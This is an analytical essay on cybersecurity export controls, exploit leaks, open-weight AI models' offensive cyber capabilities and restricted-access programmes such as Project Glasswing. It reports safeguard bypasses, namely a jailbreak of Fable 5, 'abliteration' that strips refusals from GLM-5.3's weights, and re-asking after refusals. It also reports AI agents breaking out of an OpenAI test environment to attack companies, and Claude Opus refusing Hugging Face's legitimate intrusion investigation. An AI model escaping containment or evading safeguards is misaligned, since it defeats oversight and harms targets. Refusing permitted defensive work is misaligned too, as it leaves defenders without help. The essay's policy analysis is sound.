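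Servers had supported the weak ciphers so that foreign browsers could connect, and few people bothered to remove them afterwards. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the network, such as a café's wireless router, could alter the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server would reply with a 512-bit key, the old export limit for that kind of key, and a bug made many browsers accept it even though they had not requested export-grade encryption. The attacker could then break the key with about $100 of rented computing. More than a third of websites with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable at first, including the National Security Agency's public site.

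So a limit on foreigners' security weakened Americans' security 15 years after the government had dropped the limit. This is a strong argument against requiring companies to build a weaker version of a shared product, but less of an argument against restricting who gets the full version, because that doesn't leave a defect in everyone's software.

### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

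By 2013 journalists and researchers had found spyware from European companies such as FinFisher and Hacking Team on dissidents' devices. In December that year the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, about forty countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to control tools for "intrusion software". They defined this as software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections, and that also takes or changes data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside.

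The members meant to exempt the intrusion software itself, since a victim who crossed a border with an infected phone would otherwise count as an exporter. They instead controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating it, and the "technology" (technical information) for developing it. But that information includes explanations of how an exploit works, which a good vulnerability report may also contain.

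The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a draft American version in May 2015. Companies would have needed a licence to export to any country except Canada. A researcher in Ohio might have needed one to explain an exploit to a vendor in Germany, or even to a foreign colleague in her own office, because US law treats sharing controlled technical information with a foreigner as an export. Published information was exempt, so the draft would have made coordinated disclosure harder while still allowing her to post the exploit publicly without a licence.

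BIS received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google said it would need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences. Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan because of the legal complications. BIS dropped the draft, and the United States sought to renegotiate with the other members.

In December 2017 the Wassenaar Arrangement's member states exempted from their export controls information exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to an attack, and narrowed the software controls to tools that command and control intrusion software. The American rule, which took effect in 2022, lets companies send these tools to most countries without a licence. Exporters still need a licence for many government customers in countries of concern, and whenever they have reason to know that somebody will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission.

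The final rule is workable because it depends on who the customer is and what they intend to do with the software. The 2013 definition was based only on what the software did, and software for testing a phone does much the same as software for spying on one. Spyware sellers usually know their customers, have contracts with them and often train their staff. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former FinFisher managers with supplying spyware to Turkey's intelligence services without a licence. A rule of this kind is much less useful against free tools like Mimikatz, which have no customers to check.

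### The American rule on model weights

In January 2025 BIS applied export controls directly to AI models for the first time. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country. BIS reasoned that storing a model's weights abroad increases the risk of theft.

The rule covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations (individual calculations). That would take ten thousand chips about four months if each did 10^15 operations a second. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), BIS did not believe any existing model had reached the threshold. BIS would generally have refused licences outside a short list of allied countries.

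BIS avoided one of the mistakes of the Wassenaar draft, since its rule covered model weights but not research about models. The rule also exempted published weights and any closed model trained with fewer operations than the largest published model. If a company anywhere published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, every closed model trained with fewer would become exempt. This exemption was sensible, but it meant that one developer could undo much of the control by releasing its weights.

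The threshold was still a definition of the technology. The number of operations is easy to state, but it measures the computation used to train a model and is of little use in judging whether the model can find vulnerabilities. The government cared about how hard a message was to break, and the limit on key length at least measured that.

No company ever had to comply with the AI diffusion rule, so there is no evidence of whether it would have worked. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* pointed out in July 2026 that the government could have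 revived it without notice.

### The letter of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order came in a private letter and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

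The government worried that someone had found a jailbreak that unlocked Fable's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration found only minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. If that is right, the government faced the Wassenaar problem again, because defenders make the same request every day. But Anthropic had a large commercial interest in saying so. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official told Fox Business that the company had been unwilling to address the government's concerns.

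The legal basis was also doubtful. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that BIS had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. The letter, however, treated remote access to a model as an export. It also relied on a provision about military intelligence services in specific countries, such as China and Russia, to justify a worldwide restriction. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

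Like the workable cybersecurity rules, the letter controlled the buyer, but it did so by nationality, a test that Anthropic couldn't apply. Fortra can vet each Cobalt Strike customer because it has relatively few, whereas hundreds of millions of people could use Fable. Nationality is also a poor guide to who is a defender. Many maintainers of software that Americans depend on live abroad, and an order like this would stop them from using the best models to check their own code.

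On 26 June the department exempted named organisations and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, which was much closer to the way Fortra sells its tool. It withdrew the requirement for both models four days later. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards for future releases.

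### What stands at the end of 2026

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally removed the control on model weights. In its place, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, remote use of more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If a data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, the law presumes that the exporter knew.

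The new rule depends on who uses the computing power, which is easier to determine than what a model might do. It can slow the training of new models and limit how many copies of a model a Chinese company runs, but it does nothing about weights that someone has already copied.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary arrangement, separate from developers' own vetting of users, under which American developers can give the government access to new models before release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that developers cannot realistically refuse. According to the same paper, the administration reportedly settled the details in August but did not publish them. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know in October which models the arrangement covered. By contrast,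 BIS published its 2015 Wassenaar draft, which was badly wrong about how defenders work, and within two months hundreds of people had explained the mistake.

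## How exploits leaked and how model capabilities spread

Export controls and licences can slow the spread of a tool, but they cannot recover copies that people already have. Secret exploits have reached new users through theft, capture, resale and the study of patches, and even intelligence agencies have lost some of theirs. AI capabilities spread in different ways, the most important of which is developers publishing their models' weights, which is usually legal.

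### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

In August 2016 an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools and offered the rest to the highest bidder. It said the tools came from the Equation Group, security researchers' name for a very skilled team that most of them believe belongs to America's National Security Agency. How the Shadow Brokers got the tools is still not publicly known.

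CERT-EU (2019), the security team of the European Union's institutions, dates the main release to 14 April 2017. That release included EternalBlue, an exploit for the part of Windows that shares files over a network, and DoublePulsar, a backdoor (a program that lets an intruder back in later). Microsoft had published a patch for the vulnerability that EternalBlue exploits a month earlier, on 14 March.

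Many computers still lacked that patch on 12 May, when the WannaCry attack began. WannaCry encrypted a computer's files, demanded payment, and used EternalBlue to copy itself to other machines without anyone clicking a link or opening a file. NotPetya followed on 27 June and mostly destroyed data. It combined EternalBlue with password-stealing code based on Mimikatz, so it could spread from one unpatched computer to patched ones. Both attacks caused billions of dollars in damage, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019).

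### Buckeye and capture from use

Another group had some of these tools before the Shadow Brokers leaked them. Symantec's *Buckeye* reports that an espionage group, which others have linked to China, used a version of DoublePulsar against a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016, more than a year before the leak. An hour later the group attacked an educational institution in Belgium.

Symantec does not know how Buckeye got the tools. Its evidence best fits the explanation that Buckeye recorded network traffic, perhaps during an Equation Group attack, and rebuilt the tools from what it captured. Symantec found less support for the possibilities that an insider leaked them or that Buckeye took them from a badly secured server. Buckeye never used the Equation Group's program for managing the tools, which suggests that Buckeye had only a few of them.

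To install the backdoor, Buckeye wrote its own exploit tool, which used two Windows vulnerabilities. Microsoft patched one in March 2017, after the Equation Group's exploits for it had become known, and the other in March 2019, six months after Symantec reported it. For about a year, at least two groups could exploit the first vulnerability while the public did not know it existed. The rediscovery studies by Ablon and Bogart and by Herr and colleagues could not have included a case like this.

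If Symantec's preferred explanation is right, an agency risks giving away an exploit every time it uses one. It can reduce the risk by attacking fewer targets, but then it gets less out of the exploit.

### Coruna and resale

Some exploits spread to several groups while they still work. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 iPhone exploits that formed five complete chains. The kit worked on iOS versions released between September 2019 and December 2023.

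Google's researchers saw three attackers use the kit in 2025. In February they caught part of it in an attack by a customer of a surveillance company. In the summer a suspected Russian espionage group hid it in many Ukrainian websites, where it attacked selected iPhone users from one area. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on many fake financial websites, which attacked visitors with vulnerable iPhones in any location and stole from their cryptocurrency wallets.

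Apple patched the vulnerability behind the kit's newest browser exploit in January 2024, more than a year before Google first saw the kit. Its later users therefore needed targets who had not updated their phones. This may explain why they chose targets less and less carefully, since someone with an ageing exploit loses less if a defender notices it.

Google says it is "unclear" how the kit passed from one user to the next, but infers an active market for second-hand exploits. Resale is plausible, but theft or a common supplier would look much the same to outsiders. The Williams case shows that an employee can start such a chain of transfers without his company's knowledge.

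### Working backwards from a patch

Attackers can also learn from a patch by comparing the old and new versions of a program to see what the vendor changed. This used to take an expert days or weeks. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. It also mentions that WannaCry came 59 days after Microsoft's patch, but that gap is a poor measure of how long the method takes, because WannaCry's makers could copy a finished exploit from the leak.

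Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well the company's models could turn security fixes into exploits. They gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages. The model produced a working crash for 14 and a complete exploit for eight, the first in just under an hour. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes code changes before it ships them to users, and the median gap for these fixes was 19 days. The model also worked on 21 Windows patches without seeing the source code, and built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. These exploits cost about $2,000 each.

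Anthropic ran these tests on its own model, and the Firefox exploits attacked only the JavaScript engine, which is easier than attacking the whole browser. A real attacker would also have to find targets and get the exploit to them. But the basic result no longer depends on Anthropic's tests or on a restricted model. *Open-weight models*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, summarises an October 2026 report in which the open-weight GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes that had not yet shipped into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

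### How AI capabilities spread

The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 openly. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners could use the model during that time.

Two weeks was not enough time to produce safeguards for GLM-5.3 that held. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers got past them with fairly simple techniques. The researchers also altered a copy of the model by "abliteration", which finds the pattern in a model's internal calculations that leads to refusals and removes it from the weights. The altered copy refused less and could still do most of its normal work. The security research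 firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks the firm tested, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

Someone who stole the weights of a hosted model could use them much as if they had been openly released. Public evidence of such thefts is scarce, and the best-known leaks came from people who had legitimate access. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models.

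The size of a large model's weights gives developers one defence against theft. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it over a network would take a little over two hours at a billion bits a second, but about nine days at ten million. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to restrict the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights. Such limits give developers time to notice a theft in progress, though they do not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

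A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without having its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to one model and trains another to give similar answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but most forbid competitors to do it. Distillation by a competitor resembles what Buckeye may have done, since both involve learning from someone else's tool by recording what it does.

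OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was using the outputs of OpenAI's models in this way. During the peer review of an article published in *Nature* that September, DeepSeek denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that some of the web pages in its training data contained answers written by those models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

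Outsiders cannot easily check these accusations, because the main evidence is in the accusers' account records. Even if every alleged exchange took place, nobody outside the companies knows how much the copying improved the resulting models. A developer that copies answers still needs a strong model to train, large amounts of computing power and its own engineers.

Developers can also reach the same result independently. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it attempt attacks in controlled environments, where a program can check whether an attack worked. This training doesn't require another model's answers. Since only selected partners could use Mythos Preview, Z.ai probably had little chance to copy it directly, though Z.ai could have learned from models that Anthropic sells to everyone. Outsiders may not be able to distinguish copying from independent progress without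 seeing Z.ai's training data.

### How long a lead lasts

Researchers usually measure a closed model's lead by finding an open-weight model that performs about as well and comparing release dates. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many tests, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind closed models since January 2026. On cyber tests alone, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

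*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses two kinds of cyber test. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. On simulated company networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself, it matched a closed model that was almost seven months old. One of these simulated attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for open models released during most of 2025, so the closed models' lead seems to have shrunk.

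The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model level with one from February 2026 on cyber tasks and one from December 2025 overall. GLM-5.2 therefore lagged less on cyber tasks than overall, whereas Epoch found the opposite. Lyptus Research put open models about 5.7 months behind on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

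Lbath and colleagues report longer delays. Across twelve security benchmarks since 2024, open-weight models reached closed models' scores about eight months later. The delay was longer still for finding real vulnerabilities without human help. The first documented case using an open-weight model came 9.9 months after the first using any model when most of a system's reports had to be correct, and 13.7 months after when about nine in ten had to be correct.

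| Source | What it measures | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber tests, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | Cyber tests, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General capability, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | Twelve security benchmarks since 2024 | 8 months |
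| Lbath and colleagues | Real software, most reports correct | 9.9 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | Real software, expert accuracy | 13.7 months |

The lags are longest on real software, partly because they depend on when somebody tests a model and publishes the result. The 13.7-month lag ended in October 2026 with a test of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Going by AISI's dates, that model came out around April, so about half of the lag passed after anyone could download it. Lbath and colleagues therefore call their lags upper bounds. That may be slightly too strong, because a company could also have used a closed system for months before describing it in public, which would make the true lag longer. The 13.7-month figure also depends heavily on one early source, and could fall to as little as five months without it.

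Benchmarks can also make the gap between open and closed models look too small. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. One likely reason is that developers can prepare their models for tests they have seen. The kind of task matters too, since a model that can exploit a single flaw may still fail partway through a long attack. Irregular's tests fit this pattern, with GLM-5.3 completing three of 13 simulated attacks at least once and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completing nine of ten in a separate and slightly different assessment.

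None of these figures directly measures how long a developer delays an attacker by keeping its weights private. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes the gap between release dates from the time a particular person needs to find an adequate substitute. A criminal with a stolen account may be able to use a closed model's abilities on the day it launches, if he can get past its safeguards. A hospital may need months after an open release to buy hardware and find someone who can run the model. If keeping the weights private delays the criminal by a month and the hospital by a year, it probably does more harm than good.

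### Whether anyone needed Mythos

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of the vulnerabilities it could find. The restriction achieved much less if models that anyone can use could have found the same ones. The security firm Aisle tested this in April 2026 by showing small, cheap models, several of them open-weight, code that contained some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. All eight recognised a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as one of Mythos's main discoveries.

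However, Aisle had already picked out the relevant code. Recognising a flaw in one passage is much easier than finding it among millions of lines, and a model that flagged every passage would also pass the test. Aisle sells its own system for finding vulnerabilities and argues that the software around a model matters more than the model. Its test supports a weaker claim, that a good program for choosing what to examine might get useful results from a cheap model.

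Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos. It also mentions Aisle's later claim that its system beat Mythos in several tests. But researchers without such models may still miss some of the bugs. Lbath and colleagues credit only Mythos Preview with expert accuracy in code that specialists had already searched for years.

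The gap is smaller for finished exploits. In Anthropic's browser test, GLM-5.3 had only six fewer successes than Mythos Preview in 410 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for Mythos's advantage would run from about −3 to +6 percentage points, so the two could be equally good. The interval should be wider if many attempts targeted the same flaws. Even if Mythos had a large advantage in April, an open-weight model had closed most of the gap on this one test by August.

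### Why a copied model is different

EternalBlue became less useful as more computers got Microsoft's patch, whereas a copied model could keep producing new exploits. Suppose a criminal uses one to produce ten working exploits a month, and each is useful for three months on average before users patch. He will have about 30 working exploits at any time. If users patched twice as fast, he would still have about 15, and he could keep replacing them. If he had stolen 30 exploits instead, and lost them at the same average rate, he would probably have none left after a year.

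This makes quick patching useful against a copied model too, but patching no longer fully solves the problem. The developer also cannot recall the copies, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that hosting sites can remove a model, which makes it harder for casual users to obtain.

A copied model does become less useful as software changes, because its own abilities stay the same. If defenders search the same code first with a better model and fix what they find, the copied model should find fewer vulnerabilities, and the ten exploits a month might fall to five or two. How far the number can fall depends on whether the supply of vulnerabilities shrinks, as it slowly did in OpenBSD. Public records show no sign of that yet.

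### The argument over open weights

The strongest recent example in favour of open weights is Hugging Face's response to an attack by AI agents in July 2026. OpenAI was evaluating the agents when they broke out of their test environment and attacked several companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face wanted to use Anthropic's Claude Opus to investigate the intrusion, but the model refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026). Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead.

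A safeguard that can't distinguish investigators from intruders may block defenders when they have the least time to apply for an exemption. Investigators also handle stolen passwords and private files, which they may not want to send to another company. With open weights, they can run the model on their own computers and adapt it to their own systems, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out. Better vetting could solve the problem of refusals at hosted models, but investigators would still have to send confidential data to another company.

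Open weights also make users less dependent on a few companies and their governments, because nobody else can switch off a model they have downloaded. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised doubts about the reliability of American AI services when it switched off Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026. AISI adds that some safety research, including part of its own work on how models reach their answers, requires access to the weights.

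Price matters to small teams. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 or $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not get as far. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai made a similar case for GLM-5.3, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools for defence and that a few companies should not control those tools. Z.ai gains customers if people accept this argument, but Heartbleed showed how much can depend on a small project.

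Critics answer that attackers get the same low prices and the same privacy. Once the weights are published, the developer's monitoring, filters and account bans also no longer reach the people using them. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers simply asked again. The largest models need expensive hardware, which stops some people from running them, but a criminal group can rent that hardware.

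The two sides also disagree about whether attackers or defenders will adopt new tools faster. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. The critic seems to be right about hospitals, and Delangue about large technology companies, which have the staff to adopt a new model quickly.

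The case for open weights is therefore stronger for models that help mainly with ordinary work, or that add little to what people can already download. It is weakest for a model that is much better at attacking software than any public one, at least until defenders have had a chance to use it. Developers and governments could then debate how long to delay release, which seems more useful than debating whether weights should be open in general.

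### What a few months can be used for

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. Z.ai's two weeks were too short to prepare, since few vendors could find many vulnerabilities, fix them and distribute the patches in that time. Mythos Preview's partners had about four months before GLM-5.3 appeared.

If a defender needs 30 days to search a program and confirm a flaw, and the vendor takes the usual 90 to fix it, the patch arrives after about four months, just as the open model does, which leaves users no time to install it. After the same 30-day search, a browser maker that can write a fix in two weeks and ship it three weeks later would have the patch out on day 65. In a large company, a patch for desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines, according to a study that Lbath and colleagues cite.

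Defenders should therefore start with internet-facing code that many products share and vendors can update quickly. They can also use the time to turn on automatic updates and shorten the wait between a public code change and its release, because both will help against later models too. Rewriting old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors would remove whole classes of flaws, but would take years for most large programs.

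If developers keep giving defenders each new model first and the lag stays at four months, attackers who rely on open models will always be using roughly what defenders had four months earlier. This lead helps only defenders who have access to the newer model and can fix flaws about as fast as they find them. It doesn't directly protect a hospital scanner that no longer gets updates. Its owner would have to use the four months to move it off the main network or replace it.

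## Restricting who may use the most capable models

Developers decide which defenders get to use a new closed model before open-weight equivalents appear. In April 2026, trusted access was by invitation to about 50 organisations. By October, it had become an application process with identity checks, tiers and waiting times.

### From invitation to application

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use it to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own systems and in open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million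 to open-source groups. After the free period, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including operators of power, water and healthcare systems. It chose them mainly by how much damage a successful attack on their code could do (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic did not publish their names, though Analytics Insight lists Samsung, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency among the reported members.

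Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools, and that nobody had yet built safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release. Later that month it released one model with two levels of safeguards, calling it Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for vetted organisations. This gives many more people the model's ordinary abilities, but anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards has something close to Mythos. The American government's order of 12 June followed a report of such a jailbreak.

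In August Anthropic put Mythos 5 into Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests patches, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). This gave customers some of the model's benefit without giving them the model itself. On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams looser safeguards on its other models. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that every tier of the combined programme includes a Mythos model.

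OpenAI has also restricted access to its most capable models. By June it was testing a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with selected partners. According to an Aspen Digital article, OpenAI then reportedly agreed with the government to control the release of GPT-5.6 until CAISI had tested it. In September OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own risk framework. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, but OpenAI promised in its launch announcement to widen access and loosen safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

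### Checks, permissions and records

Anthropic publishes its rules in more detail. Under its *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals prove their identity with a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie, while organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work. Applicants for the lowest tier, Defense Access, also have to attest that they use multi-factor authentication (a proof of identity in addition to the password) and that they replace, at least every seven days, the keys that connect their programs to the model.

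Red Team Access requires more evidence. A testing firm can show a professional accreditation or a recent CVE record that credits it. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and proof of recent work. Applicants also attest to background checks and to controls on where their computers can send data. For Specialized Access, Anthropic and the US government review each organisation together, and the applicant must explain what it can't do with Red Team Access.

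The table shows what each tier allows. The last column gives results from CyScenarioBench, a set of ten simulated multi-stage cyber operations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) report the results for Claude Opus 5.5, which attempted each operation five times.

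| Tier | Who may apply | Main uses | Target wait | Simulated attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No application needed | Reviewing code, patching known flaws | None | 0 of 50 |
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming vulnerabilities | Two days | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Two weeks, currently longer | 34 of 50 |
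| Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of power grids, flight systems and similar | No target | 67.6% with no safeguards |

Without safeguards, the model would complete about 34 of 50 attempted attacks, so the filters for Defense Access stopped roughly 30 of those. At the Red Team tier they stopped none. That tier still blocks some requests, such as deploying ransomware, but on this test the only protection came from knowing who the users were. The test also counts only attacks, so it doesn't measure how much legitimate work the filters block, and a filter that refused every request would get a perfect score. Anthropic acknowledges that approved users may still meet refusals for work that their tier allows.

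Anthropic normally keeps a record of what members do with the models to look for misuse. Some organisations are exempt, and Anthropic plans to let others store the records in cloud systems they control. The records may describe customers' unfixed security flaws, which would make them valuable to a thief. A security firm needs separate approval to use Claude for its clients, and its staff must review the results before a client sees them.

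Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. This is an advantage over the licence checks for Cobalt Strike, which stopped working once criminals had a cracked copy. A criminal who doesn't have the model's weights has to get past the safeguards, deceive the reviewers or take over an approved customer's account. Replacing keys every week limits the damage from theft, because a key stolen at a random moment will work for another three and a half days on average.

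### What changed at the firms with access

Glasswing gave a few firms a much better tool on a known date, which makes it possible to estimate the tool's effect. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, compared 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using any of its models. The 13 were the eleven outside partners, Anthropic itself and IBM, which joined in May.

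Mosk compares proportional changes because Glasswing firms already published far more vulnerabilities than the Chinese firms. If Glasswing firms had tripled their disclosures while the Chinese firms' rose by half, he would attribute a doubling to Mythos access. He found an increase of about 120% over the six months after the launch, equivalent to 36 extra disclosures a month for a firm that had averaged 29. Disclosures of the vulnerabilities that could do the most damage rose about two and a half times. When he repeated the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier, he found no effect, which suggests that the two groups' disclosures had not already been growing at different rates.

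Mosk also added nine Russian firms to the comparison. They had only ten vulnerabilities between them, so the result barely changed and is still, in effect, a comparison with China.

The size of the increase depends a good deal on the comparison. Chinese firms also couldn't use Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released to the public in February 2026. When Mosk allowed for a separate change from that month, the estimated effect of Mythos fell to about 63%. This is probably too low, because some partners already had Mythos in March, and that month's increase is counted as an effect of Opus. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the increase was only about 40%, and this estimate is quite uncertain. That comparison stops in May, before most of the growth. Anthropic also never named the 40 or so other organisations that got Mythos in April, so some of the 26 may have had it too. Access very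 likely raised disclosures, but the estimate that they more than doubled comes only from the comparison with Chinese firms.

The additional disclosures don't seem to have been old reports that firms published all at once. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22. Vulnerabilities found by a firm's own staff rose from about four a month to 32, which accounts for around a third of the total increase.

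Vendors fixed flaws as quickly as before. Mosk measured this with reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which records when it tells a vendor about a flaw and when the fix comes out. He could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13% relative to other vendors. Linux distributions still took a median of one day to pass fixes on to their users. However, these records contain only flaws that someone has fixed or disclosed. Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by late May, but Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month, so many of the vulnerabilities may have been waiting for a fix.

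Glasswing also affected people who search other companies' software for bounties. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had received credit for a vulnerability in 2024. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer vulnerabilities there after the launch, relative to researchers who had not worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. They were as likely as before to report at least one vulnerability in a given month. Part of the decline may have begun before the launch. Among the 981 researchers who had mostly worked on Glasswing firms' code, the decline was about one vulnerability per researcher every two years.

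Outsiders' reports to the firms still tripled, mostly because of people who had no credits in 2024. Publicly available AI models may have helped these newcomers, although Mosk's data can't show which tools they used. If experienced researchers did move because vendors were finding the bugs first, some of Glasswing's benefit reached companies that had no access to Mythos.

### Whether access prevented attacks

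In Mosk's most striking result, the share of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities known to have been exploited within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points after the launch, relative to the Chinese firms. The share was about 1.4% before the launch, so this is a drop of about two thirds, but it doesn't establish that Mythos prevented two thirds of the attacks.

But the exploited share can fall simply because firms publish more vulnerabilities. If disclosures rise from 1,000 to 2,500 and attackers exploit 14 in both cases, the share drops from 1.4% to 0.56%. This fall of 0.84 percentage points is almost as large as Mosk's estimate. He reaches the same conclusion from the number of exploited vulnerabilities. Attackers exploited about 6.5 of the vulnerabilities that the Glasswing firms published in an average month within three months of publication, and the launch did not significantly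 change this number relative to the 26 large firms outside China.

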